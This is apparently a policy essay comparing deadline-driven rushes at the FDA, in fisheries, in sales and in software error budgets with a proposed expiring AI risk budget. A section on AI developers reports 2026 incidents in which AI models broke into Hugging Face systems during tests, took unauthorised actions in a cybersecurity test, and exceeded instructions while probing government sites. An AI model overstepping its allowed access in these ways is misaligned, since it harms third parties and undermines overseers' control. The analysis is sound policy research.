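The evidence on timing is strong. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and moved to the tenth month when the deadline changed to 10 months.

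Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from rushing the last stages of a review, when the agency writes the label and consults outside experts. FDA staff worried about both steps in a 2003 survey by government inspectors. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside advisers. The evidence is weaker that drugs approved right before a deadline missed this advice more often than others, because only one of the two statistical models found a significant difference.

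### The dispute over harm

FDA officials challenged the safety claim as soon as it appeared. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied to the 2008 article, and the FDA published its own data on drugs with active ingredients it had never approved before. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later said that the 2012 paper's data contained several clear errors and that the paper left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for these, they found no robust or significant link between deadlines and safety problems.

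Two further studies, both published in 2017, reached conflicting conclusions. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used the FDA's internal database. Their team included the head of the FDA's surveillance office, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, had not been part of the dispute. In the table, a boxed warning is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label.

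| Source | Drugs studied | Result for drugs approved near the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 new drugs from 1993 to 2007 | 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning |
| FDA | 314 new drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004 | 5.7% withdrawn, against 2.7% of others; 11.4% given a new boxed warning, against 8.4%. Neither difference was significant |
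| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 new drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010 | No association with withdrawals or new boxed warnings |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 | 1.9 times the rate of safety events, including official safety notices as well as withdrawals and boxed warnings |

The FDA's figures are weaker evidence against Carpenter and colleagues than they seem. Drugs approved near the deadline were still about twice as likely to be taken off the market (5 out of 88, compared with 6 out of 226). With numbers that small, a study would usually fail to detect a real doubling. For the same reason, the figure of 6.9 in the 2012 paper is very uncertain, and one or two errors in the data could change it a lot.

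The individual cases are inconclusive too. The FDA approved one of the five drugs, the painkiller Vioxx, three days before its six-month deadline, and the drug left the market in 2004. But of the six withdrawn drugs in the other group, five were approved after their deadlines, so a long review doesn't guarantee safety. The FDA approved the sixth, Orlaam, in 18 days.

Difficult applications may also take until the deadline while easy ones finish early. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems however carefully the FDA reviewed them. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, which fits this explanation and suggests that a fast review is not dangerous in itself.

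Schick, Miller and colleagues go further and conclude that the later problems were not visible in the information available during the review, so reviewers might not have been able to prevent them. If so, a rushed review does little damage, because a slower one would have missed the same problems. Likewise, six more weeks of AI testing are worth delaying a release for only if the tests can find the dangers that matter.

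The study by Downing and colleagues probably deserves the most weight, since they were defending neither the FDA nor an earlier paper of their own. It also included more drugs with a safety event, 71 compared with at most 41 in the FDA's 2017 study. So it is fairly likely that drugs approved near a deadline have more safety problems, perhaps up to twice as many, but nobody has shown convincingly that haste is the reason.

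### December since the deadlines began

In response to Cohen and colleagues, an FDA spokesperson said that from the 1980s until the 1992 law, almost 40 percent of approvals came in December, and that approvals have been more evenly spread since (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, 2020). By 2020, December's share was about 12 percent for drugs with new active ingredients, compared with the 8.5 percent that an even spread would give.

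The most recent full year doesn't contradict this. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, reports seven approvals in December 2025, or 15 percent of the total. With so few drugs, a 12 percent share would have been only one or two fewer approvals.

If the FDA is right, much of the American surge in Cohen and colleagues' data happened decades ago. That would make the US evidence of harm harder to interpret, because the side-effect reports they use begin only in 2004, long after many of those drugs came into use. The surge's age would not explain the larger surges in other countries.

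The FDA's answer also supports the idea that a date can cause a rush without a penalty. The December surge was largest when reviewers had no formal deadlines. It shrank once each application had its own deadline, counted from the day it arrived, which would tend to spread the work over the year. However, there was then a smaller rush before each of those deadlines. Separate deadlines for AI assessors would at least keep the rushes from all happening in the same week.

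### What this means for AI assessors

A risk budget that expired every December 31 would put AI assessors in a worse position than drug reviewers. Drug companies don't seem to aim for a December decision, but AI developers with unused allowance about to expire would, at the time when assessors most wanted to finish their pending reviews.

Cohen and colleagues give several reasons why haste leads reviewers to approve drugs rather than reject them. The public and politicians count the drugs a regulator approves, but nobody can see the injuries that a rejection prevented. A rejection also immediately angers the company, and perhaps patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter adds that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. AI assessors would face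 most of these pressures. A developer and its investors would object immediately to a high risk estimate, whereas a mistakenly low estimate might do no visible harm for a long time, or might be followed by a catastrophe.

Carpenter recommends giving the FDA more staff and relying less on deadlines, but staff numbers can also fall. PharmaVoice describes mass layoffs at the FDA in 2025 and cites analysts who found that missed deadlines had risen from about 4 percent to 11 percent. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) instead reports that the agency met nearly all its goals for novel products that year, so the two sources may be counting different applications. In AI, a team large enough for a December surge would also have too little to do for the rest of the year.

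Cohen and colleagues suggest two other remedies, and say that neither is perfect. The first is to smooth approvals over time, for example by limiting each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. That limit would do little in the US, where December's approvals have averaged just under twice those of other months. In December 2025, the limit would have been seven, the same as the number the FDA approved. It would matter more in the other countries, where the surge is larger.

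Under an AI risk budget, such a limit could move the rush to an earlier date. Suppose assessors approve two models a month from January to November, which makes the December limit four. If six developers apply that month, two have to wait until January and lose their expiring allowance. Each developer would therefore try to apply before the others. Smoothing would work better if developers could keep the allowance they needed while their applications waited.

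The second remedy is a "holding tank" for drugs approved at the end of a year or month, or just before a long holiday. The regulator would delay their sale so that reviewers could look at them again after the date had passed, in early January for instance. Applying this to every month-end could mean reviewing almost half of all US drugs twice, so a regulator would probably have to limit it to December.

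A holding period between approval and release suits a risk budget better than a limit on approvals. The assessors could approve a model in late December and charge its risk to the old budget, but block its release until they had checked it again in January. The developer would not lose its allowance by waiting, so it would have less reason to cut testing short. If the second review found a higher risk, the assessors could charge the difference to the new year's budget, or refuse the release if the difference was too large.

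The second review would have to be rigorous, though. The first team might become less careful if it expected someone else to catch its mistakes, and to reverse an approval, the second team would have to overrule colleagues and disappoint a company that had already planned its launch. The second reviews would also fall in early January, when developers that had used up their allowance in the autumn would be submitting the models they had held back.

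## Fishing seasons, sales targets and software error budgets

A rush can also come at the start of a period. Before 1995, boats off Alaska shared an annual limit on their halibut catch, and no boat was guaranteed a part of it. A crew that waited a day for better weather left more of the catch to other boats. According to Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, the fleet landed its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days each year. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* describes a season of two or three 24-hour openings, so a crew that missed one lost a third or half of its chances to fish that year. A report by the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission notes that the openings sometimes caused safety problems in bad weather, particularly for small boats.

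In 1995 the federal government switched to individual quotas, which give each holder a fixed share of the annual limit. Under the rules in the Federal Register, holders may catch their share at any time during the season, which expanded to March through November. The fleet still landed 99 percent of the limit in 2010, according to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*, though it had shrunk from 2,057 boats to 1,090. The race to fish ended because no holder could take another's share.

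### Going to sea in bad weather

The best evidence that racing made fishers take more risks comes from the sablefish fishery off the US West Coast, where the main season lasted only five to ten days by the late 1990s. *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016) found that the rate of fishing on very windy days fell by 79 percent after individual quotas began in 2001. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016), weather contributed to about four in five fatal fishing accidents on that coast between 2000 and 2009, and the rate of Coast Guard safety incidents in the sablefish fishery fell by 87 percent after the quotas began. The incident figure only compares the years before and after the change, so better training and equipment may explain part of the drop.

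Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan extended the work to eight US fisheries in *A Safer Catch?*. They looked up the average wind speed at each boat's port on the day it left, and counted the day as windy if that speed passed a threshold suited to the region, from 6 metres per second in the Gulf of Mexico to 10 in the Bering Sea. Where they could, they compared each fishery with a similar one whose rules had not changed much. The table combines two Gulf fisheries that mostly use the same boats.

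| Fishery | Season before individual quotas | Season after | Change in the share of trips on windy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 days | 214 days | Down about 40% |
| Bering Sea snow and tanner crab | 16 days | 229 days | Down by about half |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 99 days for red snapper, all year for some other species | All year | Down about a third |
| Atlantic scallops (smaller boats) | All year | All year | Down 24% |
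| Alaska red king crab | 4 or 5 days | 93 days | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting | 161 days | 199 days | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | All year | All year | Up more than 50% |

The sablefish estimate is about half the 2016 one, but it is still a large fall. The crab results are less certain because there was no suitable fishery to compare them with. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that king crab and whiting crews kept rushing because they had other fisheries to get to. King crab crews wanted to finish before starting on snow crab, and many whiting crews leave for Alaska to catch pollock.

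The sablefish fleet also allows a comparison within a single year. Shortly before individual quotas began, managers opened each season with a short race, then divided the leftover catch among the boats for a "mop-up" season. The share of trips taken on windy days was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons than in the races. The crews were largely the same, so a taste for danger can't explain the difference.

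Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated how much extra expected revenue it took for a scallop boat to go out on a windy day. It took about $2,300 when there was no firm limit on the total catch. The estimate fell to $1,500 in 2008 and 2009, when the boats shared a limit that reset every quarter, and rose to $6,000 once each boat had its own quota. But the share of trips taken on windy days did not rise in 2008 and 2009, perhaps because many boats had just left the fishery.

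Individual quotas slow the race to fish in most fisheries. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 US fisheries that adopted them with a similar fishery that did not, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair. Birkenbach explains in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that, on average, boats with individual quotas took about one month longer to land 80 percent of the year's catch. In a few fisheries the season became shorter. These fisheries were mostly for cheaper species that boats caught alongside more valuable ones, and the crews may have wanted to finish catching them early.

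### If AI developers shared one allowance

The AI Futures Project's example gives each AI company its own limit, so the total risk allowed grows with the number of companies. A regulator who wanted to cap the total might prefer one limit for the whole industry. The fishing evidence suggests that developers would then race to use it up as soon as it reset.

Suppose three developers share a risk allowance of 1 percent for 2027, and each has a model ready on January 1. Releasing a model carries a risk of 0.45 percent now, or 0.25 percent after six more weeks of testing. If all three developers test, they can all release in February, for a total of 0.75 percent. But if two release immediately, they use 0.9 percent, leaving only 0.1 percent, so the third has to wait until 2028. Each developer therefore has a reason to release in the first week of January. If two did, the public would get two hurried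 models at a higher total risk than three tested ones.

A shared allowance would also weaken the incentive to do safety work throughout the year. A developer with its own allowance keeps whatever it saves by making a release safer. With a shared allowance, a rival can use the saving first, just as another boat could catch the fish a cautious crew left in the sea.

Shorter budget periods would probably make developers race more often. In the Gulf of Mexico, managers tried to make the red snapper season last longer by opening it for only the first 10 or 15 days of each month. A review for the Gulf Council, which helps manage fishing there, found that boats kept racing to catch the shared quota, often in unsafe conditions.

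Separate allowances avoid this race, but the regulator has to decide how much each developer gets, which can cause another rush. Boat owners expected managers to base individual scallop quotas on past catches, so more of them began fishing for scallops to qualify. The number of smaller boats rose from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006. Managers eventually set a cut-off date that excluded most newcomers. If AI developers expected their allowances to depend on past releases, they would have a similar reason to release more models before the rules took effect.

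### Do boats rush to use up their own quotas?

Many individual fishing quotas expire at the end of the year, so they also offer a partial test of the theory's prediction that separate allowances lead to a rush. In the Gulf, each red snapper quota holder receives an allowance in pounds on January 1, and NOAA Fisheries told holders in 2024 that anything left at 6 p.m. on December 31 would expire. Boats landed nearly 99 percent of the total quota in 2022, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Gulf of Mexico Red Snapper Individual Fishing Quota Report* (2023).

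Red snapper boats now spread their catch fairly evenly over the year. Pfeiffer and colleagues measure this with an index that is 0 if boats land the same amount every week and close to 1 if they land nearly everything in one week. The index fell from 0.72 before individual quotas to 0.26 afterwards. The old race to catch fish is over, but there could still be a moderate rush in December, because a short surge barely raises the index. If US agencies spent evenly all year apart from their usual surge in the last week, their index would be only about 0.07.

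Fishers also let a lot of quota expire when the fish aren't worth catching. In 2025 they landed 94 percent of the red snapper quota but only 42 percent of the tilefish quota, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Quotas and Catch Allowances Report*. An expiring tilefish allowance is free to use, but the trip costs fuel and wages. Training and launching a frontier model also costs money, so a developer wouldn't do it just to use up its risk allowance, but relaxing a safeguard on a model already in use costs very little.

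The West Coast groundfish fleet, the exception in the table, had separate allowances that expired even sooner. Until 2011, each boat's limit for each species reset every two months. After annual quotas replaced these limits, boats went out on windy days more often. Pfeiffer and colleagues think the two-month limits had made crews spread their fishing over more days than they wanted, and that crews with secure quotas could then give more time to fisheries where they still had to race. They treat the result with caution because the comparison boats were already on a different trend. The result is still some evidence that allowances with short windows don't have to cause a rush.

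A fishing boat can avoid a last-minute rush more easily than an AI developer can. A boat can choose a few calm days to fill a small quota, whereas a developer may have only one or two major models a year and can't choose exactly when they will be ready. The fishing studies are therefore strong evidence that a shared limit causes a rush after the reset, but they provide much less evidence about a rush before expiry.

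### Sales targets

Arbitrary dates affect private companies as well as government agencies, even though companies have profits to protect. In *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, Oyer (1998) studied American manufacturers between 1985 and 1992. Their sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning, even after adjusting for ordinary seasonal variation. Prices also moved with the fiscal year. Oyer's explanation is that the pay of salespeople and executives often doesn't rise in a straight line with revenue, so they can earn more by changing when a sale happens.

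Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured what it cost one large seller of business software when its salespeople timed deals to raise their commissions. Their commission rate rose as they sold more in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on the first $500,000 of sales and 15 percent on anything above that. A salesperson with two $500,000 deals earns $50,000 by closing them in separate quarters, but $100,000 by closing both in the same quarter. To get the second customer to sign early, the salesperson might offer a 10 percent discount, which costs the company $50,000 in revenue but the salesperson only $7,500 in commission.

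According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), Larkin's data covered 412 salespeople over seven years, with about 1,100 deals a year worth around $350,000 each. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople gave larger discounts when the timing benefited them, which cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue, or about $23 million to $31 million a year on these figures.

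The loss covers only the mispricing, and the commissions may have offset some of it by making people work harder. At another company, a contact lens maker, the gaming seems to have cost more than the extra effort was worth. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled each sales agent's behaviour and found that the company would make more profit without quotas (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). Agents who had no chance of reaching their quota had a reason to put off work until the next period, much as a developer that has used up its risk budget might delay releasing its models until January.

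A sales target is a minimum and a risk allowance is a maximum, so these studies don't test what happens when an allowance expires. They do show that employees may rush to meet a deadline even when this hurts their company. If an AI company could carry over its unused allowance, its managers might want to save it, but a product team whose bonuses depended on a launch by December 31 would still want to release. The software company also had a stronger reason to stop the rush than an AI company would, because the discounts reduced its own revenue, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

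### Error budgets for software

Some software companies already use a budget to decide when they may release something risky. Google's engineers set a reliability target for each service, such as working 99.9 percent of the time over 30 days. That target allows 43.2 minutes of failure, which is the team's error budget. New releases are one of the main causes of failures at Google, so a team can release new features quickly while it has budget left but has to slow down once the budget runs out.

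Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks stops nearly all releases. According to Real Python's *error budget*, this widely copied policy makes exceptions for the most urgent problems and for security fixes, and the freeze ends when the budget is positive again. Google describes the freeze as permission to concentrate on reliability, not a punishment. Google's *Implementing SLOs* advises companies to agree on a reliability target beforehand and commit to using the budget in their decisions, because otherwise the target has no force.

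Companies measure these budgets over either fixed or rolling windows. In *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, which gives Google's advice on the choice, Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) describe a budget that resets each calendar month. A team that overspends on the first day must stop releases for the whole month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to stop at all, because its next release might not be due until the new month. They consider this a poor way to protect customers, unless the customers also care about outages by calendar month.

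Hilton and colleagues recommend a rolling window instead. Each day, the failures from 30 days earlier drop out of the total. If a team is 20 minutes over its budget, and it lost 15 of those minutes 29 days ago and five minutes 28 days ago, it will be back within the limit in two days. In practice, they would wait until the team had built up a reserve of about 20 percent of its budget. A rolling window can also be harsh, since one bad day that uses up the whole month's budget would stop releases for a month. They admit that this may be unacceptable, and suggest that the team at least release much less often.

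Their example of day 28 shows a second way in which a fixed window encourages late risks. Leftover allowance loses its value at the reset, but the penalty for exceeding the budget also shrinks as the reset approaches. A team with 30 minutes left might want to make a release that has a 10 percent chance of causing an hour's outage. An outage on day 5 would freeze the team's releases for about 25 days, while one on day 28 would freeze them for about two.

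The same could happen with an AI risk budget if assessors revised their estimates after a release. A developer with a 1 percent budget might believe it had used 0.9 percent, then learn on December 29 that the true figure was 1.3 percent. Unless the regulator deducted the excess from the following year's budget, the developer would be over its limit for only two days. Under the red snapper rules, a boat with a share of the quota may once a year land up to 10 percent more than its remaining allowance, but the excess is deducted from its allowance for the next year.

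### Do software teams use up what is left?

Practitioners sometimes recommend using leftover error budget. grokdatum's *error budget*, a page on an anonymous technical wiki, describes a hypothetical team that has 30 minutes of budget left for the month and decides to use some of them on an upgrade it has been putting off. The page calls this rational, because customers were never promised more reliability than the target. Hilton and colleagues also compare an error budget to household money that the team is free to spend. But this is advice, and nobody seems to have published data on whether teams make riskier releases in the last days of a fixed window.

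There is slightly more evidence of a rush after a freeze. Codemia's *SLOs and Error Budgets in Practice* describes an unnamed team whose budget reset on the first of each month. When a bad release used up the budget in the first week, the team stopped releasing until the next month, then released the accumulated changes in one large batch on the first. Outages clustered at the start of each month. This account is one engineer's recollection and includes no figures.

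Hilton and colleagues report a similar pattern at Google. When they freeze changes to a service for a busy period such as Black Friday or New Year's, they expect an unusual number of failures the following week, as the delayed changes reach users. They don't give numbers either, but they have more experience. To keep changes from piling up, they tell teams to work on reliability during a freeze instead of building more features. An AI developer that used up its allowance by September could likewise work on safety until the new year instead of building up models to release in January.

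Freezes also create pressure for exceptions. For example, a company that has promised a feature for a conference may want to release it even if it has used up its error budget. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a small number of "silver bullets", each of which lets them override a freeze once. They would treat every use as a failure and investigate how to avoid another. An AI developer with no such overrides would probably ask for an exception when a rival launched a better model, and a regulator would find it harder to refuse if it had already granted one to another developer.

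### Outages and catastrophes

An error budget counts failures that have happened, while an AI risk budget would have to count the chance of one that hasn't. If a software release has a 10 percent chance of causing an hour's outage, it uses up either an hour of the error budget or none of it. The amount used therefore depends partly on luck, but the luck evens out over many releases. After 50 such releases, the team should have had about five outages. If it has had ten, it was probably underestimating the danger and can change how it works. It can also repair the damage from most outages by going back to the previous version.

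None of this works for a catastrophe that people can't undo. Suppose assessors estimate that a developer creates a 1 percent risk each year, but the true risk is 2 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82 percent, compared with about 90 percent if the estimate were right. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the estimate was half the true risk.

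## How AI developers have behaved around dates and deadlines

No AI developer has had a risk allowance that expired, but developers have faced time pressure from rivals' launches, funding rounds and legal cut-offs. If they cut testing to time releases around those dates, they might do the same when an allowance expires on December 31. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest known case of a deadline reducing safety testing.

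### Nine days to test GPT-4o

Google planned to present new AI features at its developer conference on May 14, 2024. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports, citing current and former employees and others, that OpenAI scheduled its own launch for May 13 to draw attention away from Google. The safety teams had nine days for their assessments, and one source described working days of more than 20 hours. The teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change.

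The Washington Post had reported in July of that year that the tests took a single week and that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that a week was enough for the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

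OpenAI did plan for the shortage of time. The team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was. It also agreed with executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A developer with an expiring risk allowance could likewise keep a tested model in reserve for December. But a fallback only helps if someone has time to notice the problem, and the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have little time to study them.

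It is less clear whether the hurry made GPT-4o more dangerous. The tests were not entirely finished at launch, though the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, which would have raised its rating from "medium" to "high" risk. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high rating. The company replied that the later tests used a flawed method, that "medium" was correct, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. It also said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

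Even if OpenAI is right that the method was flawed, it had to settle the question after releasing the model to the public. An assessor who counted GPT-4o's risk against a budget on launch day would have had to use the preliminary rating.

### From months to days

Nine months after OpenAI's promise of more time became public, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing time further. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) says it fell from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of a newer model, o3, had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some evaluators got less than a week and that one told the Financial Times the approach was "reckless".

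Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, since automated tests can replace weeks of manual work and evaluators learn from one model what to look for in the next. But people involved in the o3 tests said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) also repeats a claim that some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only two months into testing. If so, a longer AI test can find things that a short one would miss. In the dispute over drug deadlines, by contrast, FDA researchers argued that a slower review would not have caught the problems that appeared later.

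When a reporter asked OpenAI about the Financial Times article, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The 2025 report describes a general speeding-up that its sources attribute to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. It is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed date's effect than the GPT-4o case, though it suggests that the GPT-4o tests were not a one-off.

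A short test can also lead to a cautious decision. After only a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI treated the lack of evidence as a reason for caution, because its rule depended on whether it could rule out a danger. Under a risk budget, assessors would have to produce a numerical risk estimate from the same few days of results, and a developer whose allowance was about to expire would want that estimate to be low.

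Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that testing can also cause harm. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model kept acting as if it were in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

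Assessors would therefore have to count some risk from tests, as well as from releases, against a developer's allowance. For the developer in the introduction, six more weeks of testing would still be worthwhile if the tests themselves added a risk of 0.02 percent, because they would cut the risk of release by 0.15 percent. But a developer could use up an expiring allowance without releasing anything, for example by running tests in December with weaker barriers between the model and the internet. That would be faster and cheaper than launching a product, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

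### Did releases bunch before the EU's cut-off?

A legal deadline resembles the end of a budget period more closely than a rival's launch does, because companies know the date long in advance and can't move it. The European Union's AI Act set one for August 2, 2025. From that day, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market had to document it and, if it was among the most capable, assess and reduce its most serious risks. Developers of models already on the market had until August 2, 2027 to comply. Frontier models are often out of date within a year, so those two years could cover a model's whole commercial life. A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 therefore had a reason to release it before the deadline.

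Two well-known launches that summer don't appear to have been rushed to beat the date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, five days too late for the extra two years. But both companies had little incentive to rush. They had already said they would sign the EU's code of practice, which meant accepting most of the duties, and the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Opus 4.1 was also a small update to a model from May, so the cut-off may not have mattered for it.

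Two launches can't show what the rest of the industry did. A fuller test would take release dates from a source such as the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models and count the releases in each week for about three months on either side of August 2. If developers brought launches forward, there should be unusually many releases in July and unusually few in August and September. The same weeks of 2024 would help show whether late summer is usually quiet. Models that companies did not offer in the EU would provide a second comparison, since the cut-off gave their developers no reason to hurry.

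To tell whether anyone skipped tests to meet the cut-off, a researcher would need to know each model's release date and how many days evaluators had with it before launch. Developers could publish the number of days in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

Release dates could also show whether launches bunch at the end of financial quarters, but only if the effect is strong. If a researcher had dates for 40 major releases and timing were random, about six would fall in the last two weeks of a 13-week quarter. There would be about a 1 in 28 chance of 11 or more falling there, so the number would have to nearly double before the researcher could be fairly confident of a surge. Liebman and Mahoney had data on 14.6 million contracts, but frontier developers make so few major releases that several years of data might not be enough to detect a modest rush.

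The EU's next cut-off may be more informative. Duties for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring begin on December 2, 2027, after a postponement. As passed in 2024, the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly, but systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. If the exemption has moved with the date, a company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could avoid the duties until it significantly changes the design. That would give the company a strong reason to release the tool before the deadline, and afterwards a reason to avoid large improvements, including ones that make the tool safer.

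For AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts, the duties begin later, on August 2, 2028. Researchers could use this difference to make a comparison like the one between the Justice Department's two kinds of money. If cut-offs cause rushes, releases of new hiring tools should bunch in November 2027, while releases of toys and lifts with AI should not bunch until July 2028. An ordinary end-of-year rush would affect both groups in 2027. Researchers could publish these predictions beforehand, so that nobody could choose the comparison after seeing the results. However, most of the companies would make business software and consumer products, and they may respond to deadlines differently from a handful of frontier developers.

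### The delays of 2026

In 2026, the two developers with the best-documented record also slowed down several times. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including the Mythos 5 test. In August, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI was slowing releases as well as development.

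OpenAI paused training again in September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI tightened security and cut off internet access before restarting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause. Condon's account implies that the pause began on September 25, in which case it would have lasted six days.

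OpenAI later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's release date and fitted the tests into the time left, but in September 2026 it made the date depend on a condition. A regulator would want a developer with unfinished tests in December to let the date move in the same way. However, these three pauses followed actual incidents, and an AI developer deciding whether to rush a December release would usually have only a risk estimate as a reason to wait.

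Anthropic's next delay is better evidence, because no incident prompted it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei gives the main reasons as better alignment and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

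The delay happens to run past December 31. If Anthropic had been under a calendar-year risk budget with allowance left over, it would have had the same reason to go ahead as the developer in the introduction, because the pretraining run would have counted against its 2027 budget if it waited. It might still have waited, but in reality waiting lost it only time.

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Because the wait starts when each model is finished, it doesn't give developers a common date to rush towards.

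### Are these delays large enough to matter?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the monthly limit on risk, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small in his model because the company's other research continues during the delay.

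Lifland has a higher opinion of the waiting period. The table gives his median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume the rule stays in force as AI takes over more of the research.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
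| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the rule more harshly. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, and all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the rule would delay that outcome by only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

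Amodei replies to such demands in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), arguing that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. Häggström and Lifland both doubt that slowing down a little can make AI safe. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

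A delay too short to change the course of AI can still be long enough to finish a set of tests. The developer in the introduction needed only six weeks. But if Lifland's estimate is right and the delay set Anthropic back only a few days, the company's decision isn't strong evidence that a developer would wait when it had more to lose. Holding back a finished model can mean losing revenue every day, while a model that has not begun training is months away from earning anything.

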